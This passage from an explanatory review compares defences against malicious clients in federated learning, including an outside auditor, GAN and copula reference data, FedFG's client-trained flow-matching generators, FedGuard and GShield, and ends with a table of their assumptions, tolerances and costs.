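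Outsourcing also slows training. A round took 7.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 for FLTrust, mainly because the server has to send every update to the auditor. The server also has to trust the auditor, which sees those updates and could favour malicious clients if it colluded with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of several independent auditors.

### Where does a generator learn about the clients' data?

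*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025) proposes that the server generate its own reference data instead of relying on a trusted external dataset. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces artificial examples, and a second network, which learns to tell them from real ones. The defence uses a conditional GAN, which produces examples of a requested class.

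The generator must rely on real records, the global model or the clients to learn what the clients' data look like, and each of these sources has its own weakness.

*GuardFed* (2025) generates tabular data with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. The server uses the artificial records throughout training to compute an honesty score for each client. But a copula has to be fitted to real records, and it reproduces their faults. If a bank fits one to 100 customers from a single city, 10,000 artificial customers will still resemble that city's customers and won't reduce the sampling error of the original 100.

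If the generator instead learns from the global model, attackers can distort it by poisoning that model. Wang, Pan and Yao (2026) warn in *FedFG* that earlier defences of this kind may fail if an attack starts in the first rounds. Suppose attackers have trained the model to confuse threes and sixes. A generator that searches for images the model classifies as threes may then produce sixes. The server's reference dataset would have swapped labels, so the attackers' models would do well on it and honest clients' models would fail.

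*FedFG* has the clients train the generators. Each client splits its network into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of features and never leaves the client, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. It then trains a generator to imitate the extractor's output for each class, using a method called flow matching. During training, the client draws random noise $h_0$ and a real feature list $h_1$, and takes a point between them,

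$$h_t=t\,h_1+(1-t)\,h_0$$

to which it can add a little noise. The generator learns to predict the direction $h_1-h_0$ from this point and the class label. To create new features, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions.

Each client sends only its generator and classifier. The server combines the generators into a global generator and uses that generator's features to test the clients' classifiers. It removes classifiers whose predictions differ too much from the others' or whose accuracy is too low, then gives more weight to the more accurate of the remaining clients.

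In *FedFG*, the clients' generators give the server information about their actual data, but malicious clients can tamper with their generators too. The scores depend on the classifiers, so a client that sends an honest classifier with a distorted generator might pass. *FedFG* sets its cutoff for unusual predictions with the Hampel rule, which measures how far a value lies from the median, so it probably needs an honest majority.

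*FedFG* reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its clients also train differently, so the result doesn't show how generated data compare with real reference data. The earlier test on clients with noisy labels gives more direct evidence. Stable Diffusion images worked about as well as real ones in that test, but the clients had no influence on the generator. An outside generator is safe from malicious clients because they can't influence it, but its images can differ from the clients' data, as any outside data can.

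### A common batch or a trusted start

Two other defences from 2025 control the conditions under which the server observes the clients. FedGuard has clients train on a batch that the server chooses, which makes their results easier to compare, but an unsuitable batch could still make the comparison misleading. GShield learns what normal behaviour looks like during an initial trusted phase, so it needs a period without attacks, and it may misclassify honest clients whose data change later.

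The table compares the four schemes with the most detailed designs. The limit for each of LiD-FL, MUDGUARD and FL-OA is its highest share of malicious clients in the results above, and the limit for FedFG is an inference from its use of the median.

| Scheme | Assumption in place of matched server data | Malicious clients tolerated | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiD-FL | Honest clients have similar data, and the server knows a lower bound on their share | 60% in tests; in theory any share below 100% | Every client tests $q+1$ models per round, and only one client trains |
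| MUDGUARD | Honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble malicious ones | 90% in tests | About twice the time and eight times the communication per round with ResNet-18 |
| FL-OA | An honest auditor has matched data | 70% in tests | Almost twice the time per round, and the auditor sees every update |
| FedFG | The clients' combined generator is accurate | Probably less than half | Every client also trains a generator |
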